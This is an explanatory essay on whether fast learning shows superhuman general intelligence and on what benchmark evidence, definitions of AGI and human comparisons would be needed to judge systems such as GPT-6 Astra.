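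Several AI researchers made similar arguments in interviews that Alexander Kruel published around 2012. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and how much harder it would then be to build something substantially better. Richard Loosemore expected very little difficulty, because developers could at least increase the clock speed, the rate at which hardware carries out its steps. Eray Ozkural thought such a system would learn faster than the average person from the start, and that better hardware could take it far beyond human level.

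Paul Cohen came closest to making the argument about assimilation. He was quite sure that anything that could read with understanding would become vastly more "generative" than people within days, weeks or months.

All three were describing a system that already had human-level understanding. The question to Loosemore and Ozkural assumed this understanding, and Cohen called achieving it the hardest step, still well out of reach. Their answers support the claim that a system with human-level intelligence could become superhuman, but not that fast reading is enough to reach human level. Kruel chose his experts informally, so the interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers found convincing than of how many agreed with each.

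### A dog's mind running much faster

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a counterexample in a 1993 essay. He asked readers to imagine running a dog's mind at very high speed, then asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

Fast assimilation presumably wouldn't be enough for superhuman intelligence. A faster dog would learn the way to the park sooner. But if a dog can't grasp what a fraction is, having a million times as many thoughts won't help. The faster dog would only be quicker to reach the limit of what dogs can learn.

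Learning speed can be misleading when learners have different limits. Consider two imaginary learners. The first can never exceed 60% accuracy but halves its remaining distance to that limit every day, while the second can reach 95% but takes 100 days to halve its distance. After ten days the fast learner scores 59.9% and the slow one 6.4%. The slow learner moves ahead for good after about 144 days, and it would still finish ahead if the fast learner were even faster.

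Bostrom treats quality superintelligence as a separate kind because minds can differ in this way. According to Sotala, Bostrom's examples include animals that can't reach human abilities even after intensive training by people. Sotala interprets this to mean that these animals have the same opportunities to observe as we do, but lack the abilities needed to learn from what they observe.

Defenders of speed can reply that a person, unlike a dog, can follow the steps of any computation given enough paper and time. In principle, a fast enough person could therefore produce the output of a much better mind by working through its computation by hand. Bostrom also argues that each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. But working through the better mind's computation could take an astronomically large number of steps, and someone would first have to discover which computation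 to carry out.

Vinge's example of the fast dog therefore shows that speed alone isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the example of the fast physicist. A program may resemble the dog in one subject and the physicist in another. For instance, the language models that scored close to chance on analogies in Amharic would not have scored higher by answering faster.

### Which stage is fast?

Current language models take in text far faster than people, but learning more in the same time also requires remembering the material, connecting it with existing knowledge and using it. If a program reads 1,000 pages an hour but connects only 20 of them with what it already knows, while a student reads 30 and connects 25, the student learns more that will help with new questions. Real learners can be just as uneven, as the weather model, the mnemonist and the language models that read the Kalamang grammar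 book showed.

Language models also process text faster than they reason about it, because they take in text largely in parallel but write their answers one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. A model's reading speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can work out what the text implies.

William Uther, another of Kruel's interviewees, said that he'd had an internet connection for years and still wasn't superhuman. A program could read much more than the tiny part of the internet he had time for, but it would still need to use what it read.

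Donald Loveland told Kruel that a simulated human mind with good access to large databases could appear to have massive superhuman intelligence. It might really be superhuman at questions that call for many facts. But answering them quickly and accurately wouldn't show whether it could reason better than a person.

How much fast reading helps also depends on the domain, because a system can only read what people have written down. That includes a great deal of mathematics and programming, but much less about how to calm a frightened patient or judge by touch whether dough is ready. A system could lead in every subject that has a good textbook and still know little about subjects without one.

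### Learning per hour and learning per example

One learner can improve more per hour than another while improving less per example. Sotala also makes this distinction. Which measure matters depends on how fast new examples arrive.

Suppose a program needs 1,000 examples to learn to predict a machine's faults and can process 1,000 examples a second. An engineer needs only ten examples but takes a minute to study each one. If records of past faults already exist, the program learns in one second and the engineer in ten minutes. But if the machine is new and breaks down once a week, the engineer learns in ten weeks, while the program needs about 19 years, even if it processes examples a million times faster.

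A system that assimilates information faster will learn more in the same time if there is plenty of relevant material it hasn't yet used. Otherwise, a more sample-efficient system may learn more, even if it processes each example much more slowly.

Sotala thinks AI could eventually have both advantages. Some people learn more than others from the same experience, and child prodigies reach professional standards with much less practice than adults. Working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, and attention to detail seem to be part of the reason. If developers could improve a program's equivalents of these abilities, it might learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data".

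This argument makes the possibility plausible, but it relies on differences between people. More memory in a computer isn't the same as more working memory in a brain. GPT-6 Astra's low action counts on ARC-AGI-3 are more direct evidence, but they cover only one narrow area, and there is the same doubt about whether the model had practice on similar games.

### Expertise depends on feedback

A system that learns more than people won't necessarily become more capable in every domain, because some kinds of experience teach very little. Sotala explains this using research on human expertise.

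In one case, a fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. The lieutenant sensed something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there. He knew from experience how kitchen fires usually behave, so he noticed that this one was different, though he couldn't explain his decision at the time.

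People develop this kind of expertise only if they find out whether their judgements were right. In a 1992 review summarised by Sotala, Shanteau listed professions in which experts perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and accountants. He also listed professions in which they perform badly, including clinical psychologists, court judges, stock brokers, intelligence analysts and people who select students for admission. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never find out.

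Learning faster doesn't supply the missing feedback. An admissions officer who read applications 10,000 times faster would still not find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had taken opposing views of expert intuition, agreed that it requires a domain with stable patterns and long practice with quick, clear feedback. They considered medicine and firefighting fairly predictable, but not the future prices of individual stocks. A later review of many studies likewise found that practice made more difference in more predictable activities.

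Bill Hibbard, a critic of the idea that AI will improve explosively, argues that gaining knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time. Sotala replies that a learner can also get feedback from existing records. Chess players study grandmasters' games by predicting each move and then checking it against the one the grandmaster played. They spend more time on this than on playing opponents. A program can do the same with many games at once. AlphaGo learned from both human games and games against itself.

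This works especially well for games because a computer can simulate them perfectly. For social skills, Sotala suggests that a program could test its predictions against the vast number of conversations online. It could learn a lot that way, but those conversations show only how people responded to what was actually said, not how they would have responded to something else. To find a better way to settle an argument, the program would eventually have to try different approaches on people.

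Uther made a similar point about social skills. He said that we have no mathematical model of people to load into a machine, so building one would be the bottleneck even for an infinitely powerful computer. He added that the machine could gather data quickly by talking to everyone on Earth at once, but that some parts of learning about a system cannot happen in parallel.

### When thinking isn't the slow part

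Some steps in a project take the same time however fast anyone thinks. A plant breeder has to wait for the seeds to grow, and a doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to wait five years. If thought takes up the rest of the project and becomes s times faster, while a share w of the original time is waiting that no one can shorten, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

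This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed for a similar problem in computers with many processors. The table shows how quickly waiting comes to take up most of the time.

| Share of the original time spent waiting | Speed-up when thought is 10 times faster | When thought is 10,000 times faster | When thought is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10,000 | No limit |
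| 1% | 9.2 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If waiting takes up 30% of a project, infinitely fast thought makes the project only about 3.3 times faster, and thinking 100 times faster gives nearly all of that gain. The fast physicist could finish a proof in minutes, but if her experiment took up three years of a ten-year project, the project would still take at least three years.

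However, faster thinking may also reduce the waiting. A researcher with more time to think between experiments might choose better ones and need only half as many. If that cut the waiting from 30% to 15% of the original time, the limit would double to about 6.7.

Running experiments in parallel also saves time, but it uses more money and materials. Suppose a chemist needs to find the lowest effective dose among 1,024 possible doses, and each test shows whether the lowest effective dose is above the one tested. Testing one dose at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten rounds and ten tests. Testing three doses at a time takes five rounds and fifteen tests. Testing every dose but the highest at once takes one round and 1,023 tests.

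J. Storrs Hall, another of Kruel's interviewees, thought this was the usual situation in science. Much research consists of experiments and data gathering, which he said are limited mostly by resources rather than intelligence. He still suggested a way to get something substantially better than a human-level system, which was to make 20,000 copies of it and organise them like Google or Apple. In Bostrom's terms, that would be a collective superintelligence.

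Many copies of a mind can read separate documents or run separate experiments, but they can't shorten the time taken by a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous one. A faster mind can finish that chain sooner, but neither speed nor extra copies will shorten an experiment that has to wait for a seed to grow.

Sotala acknowledges that physics would probably need new experiments but notes that mathematics and software security need much less contact with the outside world. A system could start with the domains where it learns fastest and might become very powerful through them alone. That would be serious, but it would support a claim of superhuman intelligence in some domains rather than nearly all of them.

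### Does more thought always help?

Monica Anderson, who founded an AI company, gave Kruel a more general reason for doubting the value of speed. She treated intelligence as the ability to predict, and thought the everyday world was too complex for any system to predict much better than people do. She argued that more processing power needn't improve prediction, and that adding many capable AI systems would make the world even harder to predict.

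Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued that small errors in a forecast grow the further ahead it extends. Beyond some point, he wrote, "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates." Sotala quoted this argument in an early draft, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016).

If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, making the initial measurements 1,000 times more precise extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. The forecaster would need better instruments to get those 20 days, since thinking longer about the old measurements wouldn't make them more precise.

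Ozkural, though optimistic about hardware, also warned that an exponential increase in speed may bring only a linear increase in intelligence. If a program solves problems by trying every possible solution in order of length, each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can find solutions only about ten bits longer in the same time. Ozkural told readers to treat this measure with caution, and put the chance of a thousandfold increase in speed within five years at 10%.

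These limits are real, but Sotala points out that people may still be far from reaching them. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy, and it would be a coincidence if those constraints stopped us just where more intelligence stops being useful. Gains in ability also don't always need exponentially more hardware, since the human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Better methods can also make events more predictable. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory.

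Sotala's main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The organisers used the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, with 0.5 for someone who always gives a 50% chance. In the first year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

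This is good evidence that most people could forecast better, but it doesn't show how much better than the best people a machine could be. By the end of the second year the superforecasters' score had improved to 0.07, so no one could beat it by more than 0.07 on questions of that kind. A superhuman forecaster could show a large advantage only on harder questions or more distant events, where Lawrence's limit is most likely to apply.

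Sotala also cites a fifty-year study of exceptionally able young people. About 32% of those in the top quarter of the group earned a doctorate, compared with 20% in the bottom quarter and about 1% of the general population. So higher ability seems to bring further benefits even near the top of the human range. We can't tell from the study whether the pattern continues beyond that range, and it measured ability on tests, not speed of learning.

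Pei Wang, who works on general-purpose AI, said in his interview that he expected AI with better hardware and more knowledge to become more capable than people at solving problems. But he saw no evidence that it could be substantially better in "the principles defining intelligence". He also thought people would always do some tasks better, because their bodies, experience and motives differ from an AI's.

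Wang and Ozkural both expected more computing power to make AI more capable than people, but Wang denied that this would amount to a better kind of intelligence or bring superiority at everything. If superhuman intelligence only requires outperforming people on most cognitive tasks, his view allows for it. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency, extra speed and knowledge wouldn't count as extra intelligence.

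Anderson thought that computers would not get better at the main skill behind science, mathematics and programming until they had a lot of real-world experience. GPT-6 Astra's success on FrontierMath is evidence against this, at least for mathematics. She could reply that the model's training text contains a great deal of other people's experience, but that would still mean the model didn't need direct experience.

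### Evidence without proof

These objections show that a system can learn quickly without being superhumanly intelligent, so fast assimilation doesn't prove superhuman intelligence. It can still be evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more common fast assimilation is among superhumanly intelligent systems than among others.

Suppose that before looking at a system's learning speed, we think it has a 10% chance of being superhumanly intelligent. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard:

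1. We expect fast intake in 90% of superhumanly intelligent systems and 30% of the rest.
2. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are superhumanly intelligent, and 90 of those have fast intake. Of the other 900, 270 have it.
3. Among the 360 systems with fast intake, 90 are superhumanly intelligent. The probability has risen from 10% to 25%.

Fast intake is some evidence of superhuman intelligence, but the system is still probably not superhumanly intelligent. If 90% of the other systems also had fast intake, observing it would leave the probability at 10%. Today's language models are close to this case, since even the weak ones read far faster than people. Their reading speed is therefore weak evidence of which of them, if any, is unusually intelligent.

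Fast integration would be stronger evidence because fewer systems have it. Suppose 60% of superhumanly intelligent systems could quickly draw correct conclusions from unfamiliar material in many subjects, but only 5% of other systems could. Finding this ability in a system would then raise the probability that it is superhumanly intelligent from 10% to about 57%. This result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which would be hard to estimate. A tester would also have to rule out that the system had seen the material before.

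Laurent Orseau told Kruel that there was a 100% chance of AI vastly outperforming people in some domains, 50% in many domains and 10% in all of them. AI had already done so in chess. His other two figures were rough guesses, but the probability cannot rise as the claim covers more domains, because a system that is ahead in every domain is also ahead in many. Evidence of fast learning in one subject supports the claim about some domains much more than the claim about all of them.

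### When the inference holds

The conclusion does follow, or very nearly, if four further conditions are met:

- **The whole process is fast.** Retention, integration and use are all faster than in people, as well as intake.
- **It can learn nearly everything people can.** Across the range of tasks in question, it has no limit below the level of the comparison group.
- **The world supplies enough to learn from.** Relevant material and feedback are available quickly, and slow experiments don't take up most of the time.
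- **It has had long enough.** A fast learner that starts far behind still needs time to catch up, so a high learning rate today doesn't imply a high level today.

The fast physicist meets the first two conditions by stipulation, and she also meets the third for work that needs only thought. The fast dog fails the second. A chatbot that has just read a contract may meet all four for questions about that contract, but meeting them for every job a lawyer does would require much more.

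Speed alone is no evidence that a system meets the second condition, which accounts for most of the meaning of "general" in the conclusion. The hardest part is establishing that a system can learn nearly everything people can. Once that is established, the system's speed makes superhuman performance likely. If a system lacks that breadth, more speed mainly widens its lead in subjects where it was already ahead.

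The conditions may also be met at different times in different fields. In formal mathematics, a computer can check a proof soon after a system produces it, so feedback is quick. In medicine, it takes months or years to find out whether a treatment worked. A system could therefore be far better than people at mathematics for many years while its progress in medicine still depended on the pace of clinical trials.

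## What would count as evidence of superhuman general intelligence

Testers can't tell from fast learning alone whether a system is superhumanly intelligent, so they have to look at what it can do. The results they would need depend on the definition, and published definitions differ in how many tasks they cover, which people a system has to outperform, and by how much.

### Definitions compared

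The mathematician I. J. Good gave the most demanding definition in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine" "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." A machine would fail this test if anyone was still better at a single intellectual activity. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows a few exceptions, because it requires greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest rather than in every one.

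The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses a less demanding standard in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. His concern is danger, and he points out that a system could do great harm through its skill with language even if it were poor at robotics.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, distinguish how well a system performs from the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A "Competent" system at least matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an "Exceptional" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach any of these levels narrowly or generally. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow. To reach a level generally, a system must perform at that level on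 most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but it doesn't have to do physical tasks.

Above the lowest performance level, "Levels of AGI" compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Otherwise, a program that knew only a few French phrases could beat 90% of people at writing French, because most people know no French.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns 10% of the total score to each of ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Reading speed, perhaps the most obvious advantage of language models, is worth 1%. Exceeding the human standard on one ability adds no points, so it can't make up for weaknesses in the others. This cap also means that a perfect score wouldn't show that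 a system is superhuman.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would drop generality as a goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want systems that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure how fast a system acquires new skills. They argue that the list of possible skills is endless, so nobody could finish testing them one by one.

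Goldfeder and colleagues also object to using people as the standard. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with ordinary computer programs. In their view, people consider themselves general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with realistic limits on all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

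Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, similarly reserves "general" for an agent that can learn anything any other agent can. People don't qualify, because programs can do things that no one could learn to do, such as estimating what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice. By this definition, AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in Legg and Hutter's score or in performance over some other very broad set of tasks.

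A claim to be superhuman is a comparison with people, as noted in reply to the earlier charge of parochialism. Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition requires exceeding humans, so someone has to measure how well humans do. Measuring the speed of learning also requires choosing tasks. The faster learner may stop improving at a lower level, as in the earlier example of two learners with different limits.

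### One system, several verdicts

A system could do better than every human on tests of seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and about as well as a well-educated adult on vision and hearing, but be unable to store anything new in long-term memory. Every morning it would know only what it knew when its developers finished training it.

| Definition | Tasks covered | Level required | Does the system qualify? |
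|---|---|---|---|
| Good | All intellectual activities | Far above the cleverest person | No |
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly above humans | No, because three abilities out of ten fall short |
| Bengio | A vast array of tasks | Above humans | Probably |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Above every human | Probably not, because it can't keep a new skill |
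| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | Ten abilities | Equal to a well-educated adult | No, but it scores 90% |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Anything humans can do, plus other useful tasks | Able to learn to exceed humans | Unclear, because the test scores don't show how fast it can learn |

Two people could therefore agree about everything this system can do and still disagree about whether it is superhuman. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar example to warn against relying on their total score alone. They say a kind of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

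### Which humans?

People differ so much at any given task that there is no single human level, as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose comparing systems with a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Testers would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking).

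A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would be a better generalist than almost anyone, but it would not be superhuman at any of them by Morris and colleagues' standard. If human scores follow a bell curve and the faculties correlate at 0.5, only about one person in 100,000 would be in the top 1% on all ten. On each faculty, though, tens of millions of people would still be better than the system.

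A system that outperforms everyone in a sample may still not be better than every human. A random sample of 1,000 people has only a 0.1% chance of including someone from the top one in a million at a given task. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will cover the full range of human ability. To support the stronger claim, testers would have to seek out the best people in each field, as IBM did when Deep Blue played Kasparov.

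Organisations are harder to beat than individuals because they can assign a different specialist to each part of a job. Yampolskiy suggests that an agent combining all the abilities of existing AI programs would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Nobody needs to solve most of those problems, so this average is a poor measure of performance at human work.

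### New tasks, broadly sampled

A model can do well on a test because its training data contained the answers, as GPT-4's apparently did for older programming problems. To rule out memorised answers, Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep the tasks private and an independent body to audit them and the results. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or asking similar ones. A sharp drop in the score would suggest the model had memorised the originals.

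Keeping test questions private prevents some cramming, but a developer can still train a model on similar questions. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing each faculty in several formats, and Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark that testers keep extending with new kinds of tasks.

Passing new tasks isn't evidence of general intelligence if they are all of the same kind, since a chess program could pass any number of new chess puzzles. Sampling tasks broadly rules out a specialist whose strengths happen to match the test. If a system passes 30 tasks picked at random from the full range, it probably fails no more than about 10% of that range, because a system that failed 10% would pass all 30 only 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). If it passes 300 out of 300, the limit falls to about 1%.

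Most benchmarks don't allow this calculation, because their makers don't pick questions at random from all cognitive work. Questions that a computer can mark are more convenient to use. Morris and colleagues would include open-ended and interactive tasks that people value, even if these tasks are harder to score. Burnell and colleagues would also include tasks that people find easy, because AI systems sometimes fail at them.

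### The same information, tools and attempts

Testing a system and people under the same conditions rules out false positives caused by unequal access to tools. Suppose a system with a search engine scores 80% on a history exam, and people without one score 50%. The system appears to know far more history, but if people score 85% with a search engine, most of the system's lead came from the tool.

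Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, because customers use them together and outsiders often can't separate them. They acknowledge that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. To address this, they would give people the same instructions and the same access to outside tools.

For some claims, the people an AI is compared with should have the tools they normally use. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. If we compared it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, we would learn little about whether it is safer than the drivers it would replace.

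People and the system should also get the same number of attempts. A system that solves a problem 20% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. If the tester counts only the system's best attempt and gives people just one, the system will look much more capable than it is. Several attempts are fair if the system can identify its correct answer, but then the test should require it to choose one.

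### Averages and weak abilities

GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, up from 27% for GPT-4. It got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, and 7 for reasoning about new problems. It got 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and recall, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

GPT-5's total depends on the weights. Doubling the weight on its three strongest abilities would raise the total from 57% to 66%, and doubling the weight on the three memory abilities would lower it to 50%. Both totals are well short of 100%, so GPT-5 didn't meet the definition under either weighting. A claim that a system is ahead of people should also hold up under similar changes, because otherwise the lead may come from the tester's choice of weights.

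Reporting a system's weakest abilities reveals gaps that a high average can hide. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an index in which a system's score for each family of abilities, such as reasoning or social interaction, is its worst result on any set of tests for that family. To reach a given level, the system must pass the threshold in every family. GPT-5 would fail any level that required some long-term memory, however good it was at mathematics.

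A strict rule also produces false negatives. If a system has a 95% chance of passing the tests for each of ten families, and the results are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten. AI systems can answer the same question very differently on different occasions, so testers should repeat each test and report the uncertainty before calling a failure a weakness.

### Long tasks

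A system can pass a separate test of each ability and still be unable to combine them. Completing a long task that needs many abilities would show that it can use them together. Organising a conference, for example, takes weeks of planning, reading, negotiating and remembering what each speaker agreed to.

Long tasks also show whether a system can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly only 37% of the time. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, its success rate rises to 90%. LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that language models must become unreliable over long outputs. His calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, so only testing can show how well it describes a particular system.

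Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason to use long tasks. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. For instance, a model with no long-term memory can keep a whole conversation in its context window. This may work perfectly in an hour-long test, but they argue that it fails in work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

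### Which failures count

Adversarial testing means searching for inputs that make a system fail. Researchers have found, for example, that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can cause an image-recognition program to mislabel it. Critics often take such mistakes as proof that the program never understood what it was labelling.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree, citing a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that these programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly all of us without showing that we lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither one bizarre error nor one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, is enough to establish whether a system has general intelligence.

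The number of inputs tested also matters. A system that makes an error once in 100,000 inputs will make about ten in a million. A list of ten absurd answers therefore shows very little about how often the system goes wrong. Rare errors can still be important for safety, especially if an attacker can produce them on demand.

But odd errors count more against some claims than others. One task at which a system reliably does worse than people is enough to refute the claim that it is better at everything, but hardly matters if the claim is that it is better at a vast array of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend the possibility of general intelligence with gaps, and such a system could meet Bengio's definition but not Good's.

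The pattern of failures matters more than how strange they look. Suppose two systems each fail 50 out of 1,000 varied tasks. The first system's failures have nothing obvious in common, while the second fails every task that requires it to remember something from the day before. Their error rates are the same, but the second system lacks an ability that most jobs require.

Failures of that kind count most heavily against general intelligence when they occur in ordinary work, persist when the tester changes the wording, and continue after instructions and feedback that would be enough for a person. A weakness matters less if the system can recognise it and work around it, as a forgetful person can by keeping a diary, than if it leaves the system confidently wrong. Morris and colleagues likewise consider knowing when to ask for help essential to general intelligence.

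### The strongest systems of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Very few people could solve any of these problems, so Astra is far better at this kind of mathematics than a typical well-educated adult. The score is weaker evidence that Astra is better than the best mathematicians, who also decide which questions are worth asking and develop new theories. A test of problems with known answers can't measure those abilities. Because Astra's score is so close to 100%, the test also can't show much further improvement.

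Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. This percentage isn't comparable with its mathematics score because the two tests differ in difficulty, so it doesn't show that Astra is weaker outside mathematics. An expert in one or two of the subjects would probably do badly on most of the others, so 57.2% may well be higher than any individual would score. A team with a specialist in every subject, using the same tools, would be much harder to beat.

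Astra also learned the small games in ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people did, at least with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. This is the best evidence that its abilities extend to tasks it hasn't seen, though it may have trained on similar games.

There is less evidence about long practical work. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, so it failed roughly two in five tasks. METR's time horizons show that AI models can complete increasingly long technical tasks, but only at a 50% success rate. The measurements are also unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so they can't show whether a model could take over a project lasting several weeks.

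Memory is the hardest ability to judge, because Astra relies on notes instead of changes to its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a contortion. Burnell and colleagues would count this as memory if the notes are part of the system, since they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. A practical test would be to give Astra and a new employee the same month-long project, change some of the instructions along the way, and compare how often each needs something repeated.

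We also don't know how Astra compares with people across the full range of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues reported large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Astra could be strong in all four, but high scores in mathematics and academic knowledge don't show that it is.

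The evidence therefore supports calling Astra superhuman in some areas by most reasonable comparisons, but not yet in virtually all cognitive domains. Whether Astra meets Bengio's definition is the hardest to judge, because he doesn't specify how many tasks make a "vast array".

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Some researchers thought that AI had reached general intelligence, though not necessarily superhuman general intelligence, months before Astra came out. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who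 have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

Chen and his co-authors base their main argument on fairness. They say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models already provide. We judge whether other people understand something from their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads.

The comparison is less fair than it sounds because we can take a lot for granted about people, as Yudkowsky's argument about shared mental equipment implies. Someone who talks intelligently about chemistry will almost certainly remember the conversation tomorrow, but we can't assume this about software. There is therefore a reason, other than prejudice against machines, to require more evidence from an AI system than from a person.

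In the comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the related objection that how an answer came about is relevant evidence. A glance is usually enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. He adds that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent.

Maudlin's point about evidence supports testing AI systems on new and varied tasks, where imitation is most likely to fail. His look-up table raises the separate question of whether intelligence is a matter of performance at all. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, so they would have to call a table intelligent if it handled enough new tasks, as would Legg and Hutter. Someone who agrees with Maudlin could accept every test result and still deny that the system is intelligent.

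Chen and his co-authors also reply to the objection that language models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took one year. This is true of skill at chess, but the faster learner, like Sutskever's second student, may do better in a new job, and general intelligence is supposed to include the ability to do new jobs.

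Another objection is that language models don't set their own goals. The commentary compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when consulted. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks this dismisses the objection too quickly, because general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. Long tasks can test part of this disagreement, since a system that can run a project has to set many smaller goals, even if someone else chose the overall aim.

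Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined a stronger version of the arrival claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on capability levels, psychological ability profiles, and the efficiency of learning new skills. The result under economic definitions was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

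Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and says that others still need to check the method. The verdict on learning efficiency is probably the most out of date. It relied partly on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark, on which the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. Astra has since done far better on the newer version.

Aguilera Briones also recommends asking who wrote a definition and what they stand to gain from it. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, or in revenue, according to Keep the Future Human. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

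ARC Prize seems right not to claim that Astra is AGI, since its games test how efficiently a system learns within one narrow format.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, set a broader standard. Morris and colleagues quote his 2022 definition of AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence." He proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Marcus also co-authored the Hendrycks paper that scored GPT-5 at 57%.

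Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tests might show that a system isn't AGI, but passing all five might not show that it is. Cooking also requires a body, which their definition does not. Astra's mathematics scores are relevant to the test on proofs, but they are weak evidence of whether it could follow a film. Marcus's emphasis on reliability is harder to dismiss, because an average score can be high even if nobody can predict which tasks the system will get wrong.

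| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Far better than most people at very hard mathematics with known answers | Whether it can choose good problems and develop new theories as well as the best mathematicians |
| Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert knowledge in more subjects than one person is likely to have | How it compares with specialists who have the same tools |
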